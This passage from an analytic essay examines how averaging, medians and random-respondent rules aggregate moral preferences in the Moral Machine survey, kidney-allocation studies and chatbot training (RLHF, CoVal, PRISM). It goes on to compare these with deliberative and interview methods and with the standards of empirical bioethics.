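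Voting rules often disagree about who has won, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that which rule the car uses hardly matters once the average model is in place. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, would accept the outcome that the average model scores highest. The theorem does not establish whether averaging was the right way to represent 1.3 million people with one model.

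The researchers also compared the system's choices with those of a Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher each voter ranks it. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the votes in the Borda count came from the users' estimated models, not from the users. Each model has 23 weights, which a user's 14 answers can't determine. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that they may have had too few answers per person, but expect much of the noise to cancel out.

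Later work suggests that the models of individual people are poor. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues fitted similar models to 200 Moral Machine users who had given about 69 answers each. The models correctly predicted 60.1% of held-back answers, where chance would give 50%. Models of people choosing between kidney patients, based on about 480 answers each, reached 87.8%. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, points out that combined preferences can't represent a population if the models of its members are inaccurate.

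### Why a minority wins less than its share

Suppose the individual models are perfect. Feffer and colleagues imagine a population of two groups, with no disagreement within either group. In kidney allocation, for example, 70% of people might care only about how many years of life a patient would gain, and 30% only about how long the patient has waited. The groups disagree whenever one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer.

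The average gives years a weight of 0.7 and waiting a weight of 0.3. With both measured on comparable scales, when the majority and minority disagree, the average matches the minority's choice only if the gap in waiting time is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the gap in years.

To find out how often this happens, we can draw each pair of patients as an arrow, with the gap in years along one axis and the gap in waiting time along the other. Feffer and colleagues assume that the arrows are equally likely to point in any direction. The disputed pairs fill two opposite quarters of the circle. The minority wins a disputed pair only when its arrow is within 23.2 degrees of the waiting-time axis. Since each quarter spans 90 degrees, the minority wins about 26% of the disputed pairs.

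The same reasoning works for any two groups. Each group's weight vector divides the circle into a half where it favours the first patient and a half where it favours the second. If the two vectors are φ degrees apart, so are the dividing lines, and the groups disagree in two wedges of φ degrees each. The chance that they disagree is therefore 2φ/360, or φ/180, which is proportional to the angle between them. The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it disagrees with the majority, it agrees with the minority. This gives Feffer and colleagues' result:

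Minority's share of disputed cases = angle between majority and average / angle between majority and minority

If the minority is a fraction α of the population, the angle between the majority and the average is

arctan(α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ))

If a 30% minority's weights are 90 degrees from the majority's, the average is 23.2 degrees from the majority's, as we found above. If the groups are 150 degrees apart, the average is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's, because opposed weights cancel out and leave mostly the majority's view. Out of 1,000 random cases, the groups dispute 500 at 90 degrees, and the minority wins about 129 of those. At 150 degrees they dispute 833, but the minority wins only about 105 (13%).

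Feffer and colleagues count cases because a choice shows only which option someone prefers, not how strongly. Counting what is at stake can change the result. At 90 degrees, the minority wins the disputes with the largest gaps in waiting time relative to years gained, which tend to be the ones it cares about most. If we weight each dispute by its gap in waiting time, the minority gets about 39% of what is at stake for it, more than its share of the population. At 150 degrees, the same calculation gives only 11%. Averaging can therefore favor a minority with different concerns, but it leaves little for one that wants nearly the opposite of what the majority wants.

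### Why strategic answers make this worse

A group can also gain by misreporting its priorities. In the kidney example, the majority could pretend that a long wait counts against a patient, and report a weight of 0.90 for years and −0.43 for waiting. If the minority honestly reports a weight of 1 for waiting, the average weight for waiting is

0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0

The average now considers only years gained, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve its position by changing its own report.

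Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of reports that neither group has a reason to change. No such equilibrium exists if a 30% minority's vector is more than about 155 degrees from the majority's. Exaggeration helps the minority much less. Against an honest majority 90 degrees away, exaggerating can raise the minority's share of disputed cases only from about 26% to 28%.

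Moral Machine users had little reason to lie, because their answers wouldn't control any car. People would have more reason to lie in a survey used to decide who gets a kidney, and patients' groups could tell their members how to answer. Reliability checks wouldn't catch these people, because someone can give the same false answer every time.

### Medians and randomly chosen respondents

Other aggregation rules would treat the 30% minority differently. The table shows its share of disputed cases if everyone answers honestly.

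| Rule | Groups 90° apart | Groups 150° apart | Can one person gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each case | 0% | 0% | No |
| Median of each weight | 0% | 0% | No |
| Average of the weights | 26% | 13% | Yes |
| Randomly chosen respondent | 30% | 30% | No |

A median resists exaggeration because someone whose weight is above the median can't move it by reporting a higher one. But when 70% of people have the same weights, the median matches those weights and the other 30% have no effect on it. Averaging seems less fair to the minority than a proportional rule, but fairer than a median or a majority vote.

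Choosing one respondent at random and letting her answers decide the outcome gives each group, on average, its exact share of the decisions. Nobody has a reason to lie, because her answers matter only if she is chosen. Feffer and colleagues report two old objections from economists, that the rule leaves too much to chance and that it ignores everyone except the person chosen. The rule could also treat two identical pairs of patients in opposite ways because the hospital drew a different respondent each time. The patient who lost would have a good complaint, since similar cases should be treated similarly.

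Proportional influence isn't always desirable. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) describes the general idea that if a group makes up some fraction of the voters and its members agree enough, it should influence about that fraction of the outcome. This is attractive when voters elect a committee. But suppose 5% of respondents would refuse kidneys to patients with red hair. If a randomly drawn respondent decided each case, this group would decide 5% of the cases in which they disagree with everyone else, whereas under a majority vote they would decide none. A minority should get its share only if a hospital could defend acting on its view, and no aggregation rule can determine that.

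### What survives without the assumptions?

Feffer and colleagues' percentages depend on several simplifications, including the assumption that all weight vectors have the same length, which gives everyone equal influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues do not describe any such rescaling. In their model, a longer vector means that a person's choices are more predictable. If the minority's vectors were twice as long as the majority's, the minority would win about 45% of disputed cases at 90 degrees. If they were half as long, it would win about 13%. Averaging without rescaling therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently. Keswani and colleagues found with kidney patients that these tend to be people who consider fewer characteristics.

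The formula also holds only if each group agrees internally. If members of the minority disagree among themselves, their weights partly cancel out and the minority loses influence. A united minority facing a divided majority has more influence than the formula implies.

The third simplification is that cases are symmetric, with arrows pointing in every direction equally often. If kidney patients differed greatly in how long they had waited and little in how many years they would gain, the minority would win most disputes. Real cases can also be lopsided in a way that helps a very small group. Suppose 98 people in 100 give a victim's sex no weight and two give a weight of 1 to saving women, so the average weight is 0.02. If a car has to hit either a man or a woman and the outcomes are otherwise the same, that small advantage gives the woman the higher score every time. Nearly everyone in Bigman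 and Gray's survey chose equal treatment of men and women when that option was offered, yet averaging could still produce a car that always saves the woman in such cases. Averaging also treats people who have no preference the same as people who think it would be wrong to take sex into account, since both might give sex a weight of zero.

Without these assumptions, we can't predict how many disputes a minority will win, and averaging doesn't guarantee it any particular share. But the majority can get its way by lying no matter which cases come up, because it can make the average match its own view exactly.

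### The hidden voting rule in chatbots

Chatbot developers also combine conflicting answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of a model's responses, and engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recent research on this method, explains that it usually treats disagreement as noise around a single correct answer. When people really disagree, the training procedure acts as a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose.

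Under ideal conditions, that rule is a Borda count, which scores a response by how often people prefer it to another response picked at random. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and the rest prefer B, so A wins. Now add C, a clumsier version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. A scores 60%, because 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. B scores 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C, so B now wins even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a practical problem, because language models produce many near-copies of the same response.

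Real reward models can do even worse than a Borda count. They score all responses with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response above another when everyone prefers the second.

How a chatbot uses the scores also affects how much influence minorities have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a model chooses between responses with the probabilities it has learned, this is on average the same as following a randomly chosen respondent each time. A 30% minority would then get its preferred response about 30% of the time. But if engineers train the chatbot hard to maximise the scores, it will give the majority's preferred response nearly every time. Halpern and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "preference collapse". The same survey answers can therefore produce proportional influence or majority rule, depending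 on a setting that looks purely technical.

One remedy is to keep more than one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn several reward models, each representing a different part of the population, and then show the user several responses or choose the model that fits her best. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to reduce many people's rankings to a few representative ones. It finds that one form of proportionality can be guaranteed if preferences have a simple structure, for example if the options lie on a line and people like each one less the further it is from their favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists protecting minority values as a problem that is still unsolved, because it has to be done without over-personalising models or letting people manipulate the ones built for particular groups. These remedies also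 suit chatbots much better than hospitals, because a chatbot can give users different answers to the same question, while a hospital can give a kidney to only one patient.

### An aggregation rule needs a moral justification

The best argument for averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If society's preferences between risky prospects satisfy the standard conditions of rational choice, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this theorem to defend a utilitarian standard, and show that under their assumptions the average weight vector produces the most total welfare.

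Following a randomly chosen respondent would lose 15.7% of the possible welfare gain over random decisions in a set of kidney choices, and 41.8% in the Moral Machine data. The difference makes sense because people in the kidney data mostly agreed about which way each characteristic should count and disagreed about how much, while Moral Machine users often disagreed about the direction. In theory the loss can be far greater. Suppose 70 people slightly prefer one option, by one unit of welfare each, and 30 people strongly prefer the other, by five units each. The second option is better by 150 units to 70, but a randomly chosen respondent has a 70% chance of picking the first.

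This argument depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, which forced choices don't allow. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer how strongly a person feels from the pattern of their choices, so someone who answers predictably appears to have more at stake than someone who wavers. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person can't even distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

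Counting moral judgements as welfare is also odd, because a respondent who thinks a kidney should go to the patient who has waited longest usually gains nothing when it does. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total welfare while ensuring that nobody falls below a chosen floor, by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise do badly. In data on chatbot responses, the floor protected people whose preferences the system would otherwise have served worse than random choices would. Applied to kidneys, it would protect respondents who dislike the hospital's decisions, including any who object to treating red-haired patients, but not the patients, who appear only as descriptions in the questions.

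Someone also has to decide who counts as a voter before the answers can be averaged. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits the Moral Machine data with one weight vector for each of 137 countries and treats each country as a voter. If these votes count equally, a person in a small country has far more influence than one in a large country. A minority within a country also loses much of its influence before the countries' votes are combined. Counting respondents equally would favour the countries where the Moral Machine website was popular. Discarding conflicting answers is also a way of aggregating them, as when OpenAI removed conflicting criteria from CoVal, its dataset of public views on chatbot responses.

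Each of these decisions is part of the bridging premise. To conclude from 1.3 million sets of weights how a car ought to behave, we have to assume that it should follow their average, their median or some other combination, and we can't learn from the survey which one is right. Oregon's health commissioners noticed a similar assumption in their formula because they could read the list it produced. With an average weight vector, somebody has to work out what it implies for particular cases before anyone can judge whether those decisions are defensible. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their method makes such consequences easier to see and contest, but they leave open who should choose the weights and the floors.

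## Is it better to ask people for reasons, or to let them deliberate?

A developer can see from the average weights in a preference model how strongly people count a kidney patient's drinking against her, but not why. One person may think a heavy drinker will probably damage the new kidney, while another thinks she brought the disease on herself. They would disagree about a patient who drank for years and then stopped for good. A developer who knows only their choices can't foresee this disagreement or judge who has the better argument.

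Many bioethicists who want to reach ethical conclusions prefer interviews and group discussions to polls. Someone who explains her answer may mention a consideration the researcher left out, object to the question, or notice that she doesn't believe what she has just said. In a group, she also has to respond to people whose experience differs from hers. However, the samples are small, so they can show that a view exists but not how common it is.

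### Who draws the conclusion?

Once people have given their reasons, somebody still has to work out a norm. Davies, Ives and Dunn (2015), in *A systematic review of empirical bioethics methodologies*, found 32 published methods for getting from data about people's values and experiences to a normative conclusion. In 18 of these, which they call "consultative", researchers collect people's views and then reason without them. Only four are purely "dialogical", meaning that participants help reach the conclusion, and the remaining ten mix the two or fit neither description. In ten of the consultative methods the researcher looks for coherence, and five of those use reflective equilibrium. In the other eight, it is unclear how the researcher gets from the data to the norm.

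In *Empirical Ethics as Dialogical Practice*, Widdershoven, Abma and Molewijk (2009) describe a project that used dialogue to develop guidelines on coercion in psychiatry. They regard experience as the source of moral wisdom, so they begin by collecting participants' stories. Participants then compare their experiences, both with others in the same position and in mixed groups, and draw conclusions for practice together. The ethicist guides the discussion but doesn't decide its outcome. According to Davies and colleagues, the process starts with whichever group is usually heard least. This makes sense in psychiatry, where a patient may be afraid to contradict the doctor who can keep her in hospital.

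*Dual-roles and beyond* describes a study of psychiatric coercion in which Dunn and colleagues interviewed psychiatrists, patients and family carers about community treatment orders, which require patients to accept treatment while living outside hospital. The researchers themselves concluded that nothing justifies these orders in principle, and that doctors have to argue for each one on its merits. This may well be right, but in a study of this kind, a patient whom the researchers misunderstood has no chance to correct them before they reach their conclusion.

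Dialogue gives her that chance, but it needs a bridging premise of its own, such as "people ought to follow a norm if those it affects agreed on it after a fair discussion". This is more plausible than the premise that majority opinion makes an act right, because the participants have had to answer objections. But patients might agree because they are tired of arguing, and prejudiced people could still want to turn away red-haired patients after a week of discussion. Davies and colleagues add that a conclusion reached by a particular group may not hold for anyone else. This is a bigger problem for an AI company than for a hospital ward, because the company's chatbot will talk to people who took no part in the discussion.

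There is some evidence that discussion changes what professionals do. In *The significance of ethics reflection groups in mental health care*, staff who had discussed coercion in structured groups said they became more aware of how they used it, even in cases the groups hadn't covered. They also thought the groups might have reduced its use. But these are the staff's own impressions, and patients are better placed to say whether a ward has become less coercive.

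### What changes when people deliberate?

A citizens' jury is a small group of lay people who hear from experts, discuss a question and give a verdict. NICE's Citizens Council worked in much the same way. A series of Dutch discussions in 2023 used a related format, but most participants were professionals or representatives of interested organisations.

The Netherlands doesn't automatically pay for very expensive new drugs. It puts them in a "Coverage Lock" while officials assess them and negotiate the price. Drugs spent an average of 510 days there in 2021 and 2022. Bomhof, Smids and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*, held three discussions about whether patients should be able to get these drugs during the lock. Each lasted about four hours and had seven or eight participants, including a doctor, an insurer, a policymaker, a patient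 representative, someone from the drug industry and one ordinary citizen.

Participants received a summary of the arguments beforehand. They considered three policies: letting a company, insurer or hospital pay for the drug, letting patients pay for it themselves, and giving nobody access. Each person put stickers on a poster to show how strongly they supported each policy. They then discussed each policy for about an hour and placed stickers again.

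Most participants favoured access, at least to clearly beneficial drugs, and wanted the drug company to pay. They mostly opposed letting patients pay, because richer patients would get treatment that poorer ones couldn't afford. One participant disagreed, arguing that the government shouldn't stop people from spending their own money on their health. Bomhof and colleagues identify four main themes in the discussions, one of which is that attitudes shifted when participants heard other perspectives.

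At the end, the researchers also asked participants whether any argument had changed their minds. This is an advantage over the experiments that repeated the same kidney question, which could detect a change in opinion but not the reason for it. A participant has learned something if, for example, she now opposes private payment because she hadn't thought about poorer patients before.

But the design can't rule out social pressure. Participants placed their stickers on a shared poster, and a lone citizen might hesitate to disagree with a doctor and an insurer. The researchers had also written the summary of arguments, so they influenced which considerations came up. A stricter test would use secret ballots and a comparison group that read the same summary without discussing it. If the discussion group alone changed its mind, we could attribute the change to the discussion. We would still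 need to ask whether the arguments that caused it were good.

### How people reason about kidneys

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public. The researchers asked them to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which characteristics should count, chose between the patients in each of three pairs, and explained their choices.

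If a preference model gives each characteristic a fixed weight, a patient's fifth child adds as many points as her first. Half of the participants reasoned in ways that don't fit such a model. One thought it mattered whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, because a child's suffering at losing a parent is enormous in either case. Others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two thought that child dependants should count only if the children, or the patient, were young.

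Some participants ranked the characteristics instead of adding them up. One looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than three years, and that she has to choose between these patients two at a time:

| | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10 | 2 |
| Patient B | 12 | 1 |
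| Patient C | 14 | 0 |

She prefers A to B and B to C because, in each pair, the years are close and the patient she chooses has more dependants. But she prefers C to A, because a four-year difference is not close. These choices form a circle, so no scoring system can reproduce them. A developer who sees only the choices will probably treat one of them as noise. An interviewer could show her the circle and ask which choice she wants to give up.

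While explaining themselves, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a characteristic was relevant. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. That is a good reason to change one's mind, and a developer could respond by asking people about quality of life directly.

Interviews also have weaknesses. People may invent a reason after choosing, and these participants often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. This confusion may not matter much if the aim is to find a good rule, because a rule can be worth considering even if the person who proposed it didn't follow it. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that simple models can predict people's choices between kidney patients well, though such models may not describe anyone's reasoning accurately. But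 a patient who doesn't get the kidney deserves a better explanation than that a model usually predicts what people would choose.

### Can a model correct people's judgements?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want AI to predict what people would decide under better conditions. Their example is a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Their method has five steps:

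1. Ask the public and doctors which characteristics should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Edit the list, add characteristics that ethicists have proposed, and check the result with new respondents.
3. Have people choose between patients when these characteristics conflict, with the option of tossing a coin.
4. Train a model to predict each person's choices.
5. Estimate how ignorance, confusion and bias affected the choices, and correct the predictions.

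Researchers would measure ignorance by giving people different amounts of information and seeing how their answers change. They would measure confusion by comparing the choices people make when patients differ in three, six or nine ways. To reduce bias, they would leave out characteristics such as race, then check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney. This check is necessary because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal a patient's probable race.

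The idea of correcting for ignorance comes from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that corrected judgements are evidence of what is right, not that they are always right. The surgeon would still make the decision, but if the model disagreed with him, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to consult someone else.

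Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that correcting moral judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias doesn't impose outside standards, because most people already agree that their judgements shouldn't depend on these things. A critic can accept this and still object that researchers need their own values to decide what counts as an error. The objection is clearest for bias, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg define partly as the influence of features that *should not* affect a judgement. Most of their respondents said that a patient's religion should not affect who gets a kidney, so removing its influence holds those respondents to their own standard. But if a man sincerely believes that members of his faith should come first, the same correction holds him to a standard he rejects. Hospitals should certainly ignore his view, but the justification is a moral argument against it rather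 than a better prediction of what he thinks.

Confusion is also hard to identify. Suppose someone gives waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in another. This could be a mistake, but a participant in the kidney interviews who did the same explained that waiting time mattered more in one pair because those patients were more alike in other ways. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that confusion may be difficult to distinguish from this kind of sensitivity to context. A researcher who mistakes such sensitivity for confusion will wrongly correct a considered judgement.

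Even to correct respondents' ignorance, researchers have to choose which facts to give them. They could tell respondents how well former drinkers do after a transplant, or how many people who never drank die on the waiting list. Both facts are relevant, and they could push answers in opposite directions.

The best reply is to let people accept or reject each correction. This would work for the surgeon, who could later check whether the model's changes reflect his values. It would be harder in "artificial improved democracy", Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's term for applying the method to surveys of the general public. Policymakers would then be using answers that nobody had given. A citizens' jury tries to reduce the same errors by giving people information and time to think, and its members can refuse to be corrected.

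### Criteria written by the public

Chatbot developers have also started to ask about the reasons behind people's choices. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI built with about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants saw contested prompts from an earlier OpenAI study, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses. They then rated six criteria for a good response, from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to 10 (the chatbot should do this), and could write and rate their own. After OpenAI removed unusable material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

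OpenAI released the data in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, and gives a response credit for each criterion it meets:

Credit = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^¼

If two criteria have the same average rating, one that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated. Each criterion written by a participant was rated only by that participant, so the criteria OpenAI supplied have a built-in advantage. The core version keeps up to four criteria per prompt, chosen for their high ratings and compatibility with one another. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

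In a test of the scores, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Individuals are harder to predict partly because they disagree with each other. If 65% of people prefer one response, a single score can match the preferences of at most 65% of them. The criteria may therefore describe the group fairly well but still predict an individual user's preferences poorly.

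The core version can also leave out the disagreement a developer most needs to know about. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants gave positive average ratings both to stating "a clear moral objection" and to keeping "a neutral, non-judgmental tone", which are hard to combine. Neither is among the four core criteria, which are that the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge stereotypes, mention the business advantages of hiring women, and not encourage men-only job advertising.

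Choosing compatible criteria also takes moral judgement. Another prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. People who regard that as settled will see no conflict between the two, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs will think the chatbot has taken a side. The second criterion may be right, but it needs to be defended as a moral claim. OpenAI used language models and human reviewers to decide which criteria were compatible, so its process involved this moral judgement even if nobody recognised it.

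CoVal is better described as recording people's preferences in more detail, though Hitzig and colleagues say that it records *why* people prefer a response. "Present arguments for and against" describes the response someone wants, but she might want it because she respects the user's independence, because she thinks the evidence is mixed, or because she distrusts OpenAI. These reasons have different implications for a question on which the evidence is overwhelming.

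### Turning reasons into principles

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) begins with reasons that people wrote down. In one example, a user types a sentence with two made-up words, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two responses politely ask what it means. The person comparing them preferred the longer one because the shorter one seemed a little snarky in telling the user to rephrase the question in English. A developer who saw only the choice might misread it as a sign that people like detail.

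Bell and colleagues had a language model turn such reasons into general principles, group the similar ones and summarise each group. They kept the five principles that best predicted people's choices. They then added five more from PRISM, a survey in which people described in their own words how AI should behave. For comparison, they used an older method to derive ten principles from the choices alone.

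Of 51 people who compared the two lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. But when 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, the principles derived from choices alone had slightly higher averages on all nine measures, although most of the differences could easily be due to chance. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a set of principles partly by how well it works as a whole. For example, if a list contains only good advice about clear writing, people may approve of each item but find the list inadequate once they notice that it never mentions harm.

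The study doesn't show that the written reasons made the new list better. Only that list included principles from PRISM, and PRISM's respondents mentioned safety and fairness much more often than people who were comparing responses. Every comment that praised safety, ethics or fairness came from someone who preferred the new list. The PRISM principles could therefore explain most of its success. To test whether the written reasons helped, researchers would need to compare two lists that differ only in whether the method had access to them.

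The way the method selects principles also makes them harder to justify. It keeps a principle drawn from the written reasons if that principle predicts choices well, and one drawn from PRISM if many similar statements cluster closely around it. A bad reason that many people share could pass both tests. Bell and colleagues recognise that these scores don't amount to public support, because the people who supplied the reasons never saw the resulting principles. They describe the lists as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

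### What people mean by truthfulness

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 PRISM answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while no other value reached 25%. Most of these respondents only used words like "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on experts and reputable sources, or on scientific methods such as peer review. A few wanted it to state unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing.

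Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go a little too far in concluding that people define truthfulness differently. Someone who trusts experts and someone who wants to hear all sides can agree that a true statement fits the facts, and disagree only about how to find out what the facts are. Most respondents didn't elaborate, so we can't tell how many disagree even about that. But developers still face a practical conflict that they can't settle by citing the 49%. If a user asks whether a vaccine is safe, a chatbot that reports the expert consensus will satisfy one group, and one that gives equal space to the dissenters will satisfy another.

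The answers averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what first came to mind. Someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers also agreed only moderately about which values the answers expressed (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). We should therefore treat the percentages as rough.

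Open answers still reveal things that choices between responses don't. Respondents often set conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to. They also asked for accuracy, though they may not notice errors. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 12 responses that made factual claims and found errors in nine. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are weak evidence, but they show how training a chatbot only on people's choices could make it less truthful, against those people's wishes.

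### Do reasons narrow the gap?

Counting people's reasons does no more to close Hume's gap between facts and norms than counting their votes does. "Half of the respondents asked for truthfulness because they distrust AI companies" is just as descriptive as "half of the respondents asked for truthfulness". *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships* says that researchers have to explain both how their data inform a normative conclusion and why that conclusion is justifiable. A list of people's reasons helps explain how, but the researchers still have to supply the justification.

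But we can judge whether a reason is any good, which we can't do with a vote. One participant thought hospitals should ignore how many dependants a patient has, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Someone could reply that it is worse for two children to suffer than for one. Neither argument gets stronger if more people agree with it. If a hospital adopts one of them and defends it as its own, it no longer matters that the argument came from an interview. Reasons can therefore suggest a bridging premise, which a percentage can't, but somebody still has to show that the premise is true.

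Deliberation is a good way to test such a premise, because people can raise objections before anyone acts on it. In the case of the manager who doesn't want to hire women, interviews might show that some people want the chatbot to keep a neutral tone because they think he will stop listening if it scolds him, and that others want it to object morally because silence would look like approval. A jury that heard both reasons might propose a response neither group had thought of, in which the chatbot refuses to help, says the plan is unfair, and explains the law without insulting him. The developer could then test whether managers keep reading, but would still have to argue that a chatbot ought to take a side against discrimination even when the user would prefer that it didn't.

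## How well do the AI companies' public-input exercises meet the standards of empirical bioethics?

A company that consults the public about its chatbot has to work out a rule from people's answers. Bioethicists have written standards for research that does this, and we can use them to judge how well OpenAI and Anthropic have done it.

### Fifteen standards

Sixteen academics in five European countries, including Salloch, Mertz and Widdershoven, set the standards. *Standards of practice in empirical bioethics research* (Ives, Dunn and colleagues, 2018) describes their modified Delphi process (unrelated to the AI model called Delphi). In a Delphi process, experts usually fill in anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. Ives and colleagues replaced the questionnaires with two and a half days of discussion in May 2015, because most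 participants were working in a second language and might not have meant the same thing by the key terms. The group held its final votes online because discussion can put pressure on people to agree. A standard needed the support of at least 13 of the 16.

| Domain | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Aims | 1. Address a normative issue that is oriented towards practice. 2. Integrate empirical methods with ethical argument to address it. |
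| Questions | 3. Explain how the research questions address the issue. |
| Integration | 4. State how they think facts and norms are related. 5. Explain and justify the method of integration, including what they combine with what, how, and who does it. 6. Carry out and report this analysis transparently, consistently and rigorously. |
| Empirical work | 7. Meet the standards of the disciplines their methods come from. 8. Adapt those methods where necessary, and justify doing so. 9. Show that the methods fit the normative aim and the approach to integration. 10. Consider the assumptions built into the methods. |
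| Normative work | 11. Set out the ethical issues and relate them to existing literature. 12. Provide explicit and robust normative analysis. |
| Training and expertise | 13. Be competent, as individuals or as a team, in ethics, empirical research and integration. 14. Know the basics of bioethics and understand the other fields they use. 15. Make sure that team members can acquire or improve these skills. |

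The standards on integration concern the step that studies most often leave out. Suppose a researcher finds that 70% of adults would give the last intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients, and she recommends that hospitals do so. Under standard 4, she must say how she thinks a survey can bear on what hospitals ought to do. She might regard the answers as evidence of what is right, or think that citizens are entitled to a say in how hospitals ration care. Under standard 5, she must explain and justify her method. She may have removed answers from people who misunderstood the question and then, with two colleagues, tested the rest against several ethical theories. Under standard 6, she must report the reasoning itself, so that a reader can follow it from the 70% to the recommendation.

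Standard 4 requires a researcher only to state her position, not to defend it. The group thought it too much to expect every paper to defend a theory of how facts relate to values. This is reasonable when the theory has a long literature behind it, but a researcher could also write that majority opinion determines what is right, cite somebody who agrees, and meet the standard. The standards can get a researcher to state her bridging premise, but they don't test whether it is true. Ives and colleagues accept this limit. They describe most of the standards as formal, meaning that researchers have to attend to certain things and readers have to judge how well they did so.

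Standard 12 caused the most disagreement. The original version, which fell one vote short, required an ethical argument, defined by the group as an attempt to convince someone to adopt a position. Some participants thought normative work could also mean pointing out considerations people had missed, without telling them what to conclude. Others replied that anyone who says what decision-makers should consider is already arguing for something. The group switched to the broader term "normative analysis", and the standard passed with 13 votes. An AI company has little room to offer analysis without a conclusion, because its chatbot will behave in some way whether or not the company reaches one. If the company adopts a rule and says that public opinion supports it, the company should give people an argument for the rule.

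The votes of sixteen bioethicists are themselves attitude data, so they can't show that researchers ought to follow the standards. The group's reasons support the standards better. If a researcher doesn't explain how she got from her data to her conclusion, nobody can find a mistake in that step.

### The dispute over standardising the field

Carter warns in *Debating diversity* (2018) that students, newcomers and editors who want a rulebook may use the standards to decide what counts as empirical bioethics at all. Ives and colleagues exclude research that only describes how ethical issues arise in practice. Carter thinks this leaves out much useful work on how lay people and professionals reason.

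Carter also finds the process circular. Before the meeting, the organisers asked participants to accept a definition of empirical bioethics as research that integrates social science with ethics. We only need to integrate things that are separate, so the definition seems to depend on facts and norms being separable, which Carter and some of the participants doubt. The scores don't show this disagreement, because all sixteen participants voted for standard 6, even though some thought there was nothing to integrate.

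Cribb (2018), in *Let's talk about standards*, expects people to apply the standards inconsistently because they will interpret "integration" differently. Cribb also asks how large a piece of research has to be before the standards apply to it. If one project in a programme only collects interviews and another uses them in an ethical argument, it is unclear whether each project, each paper or only the whole programme has to comply.

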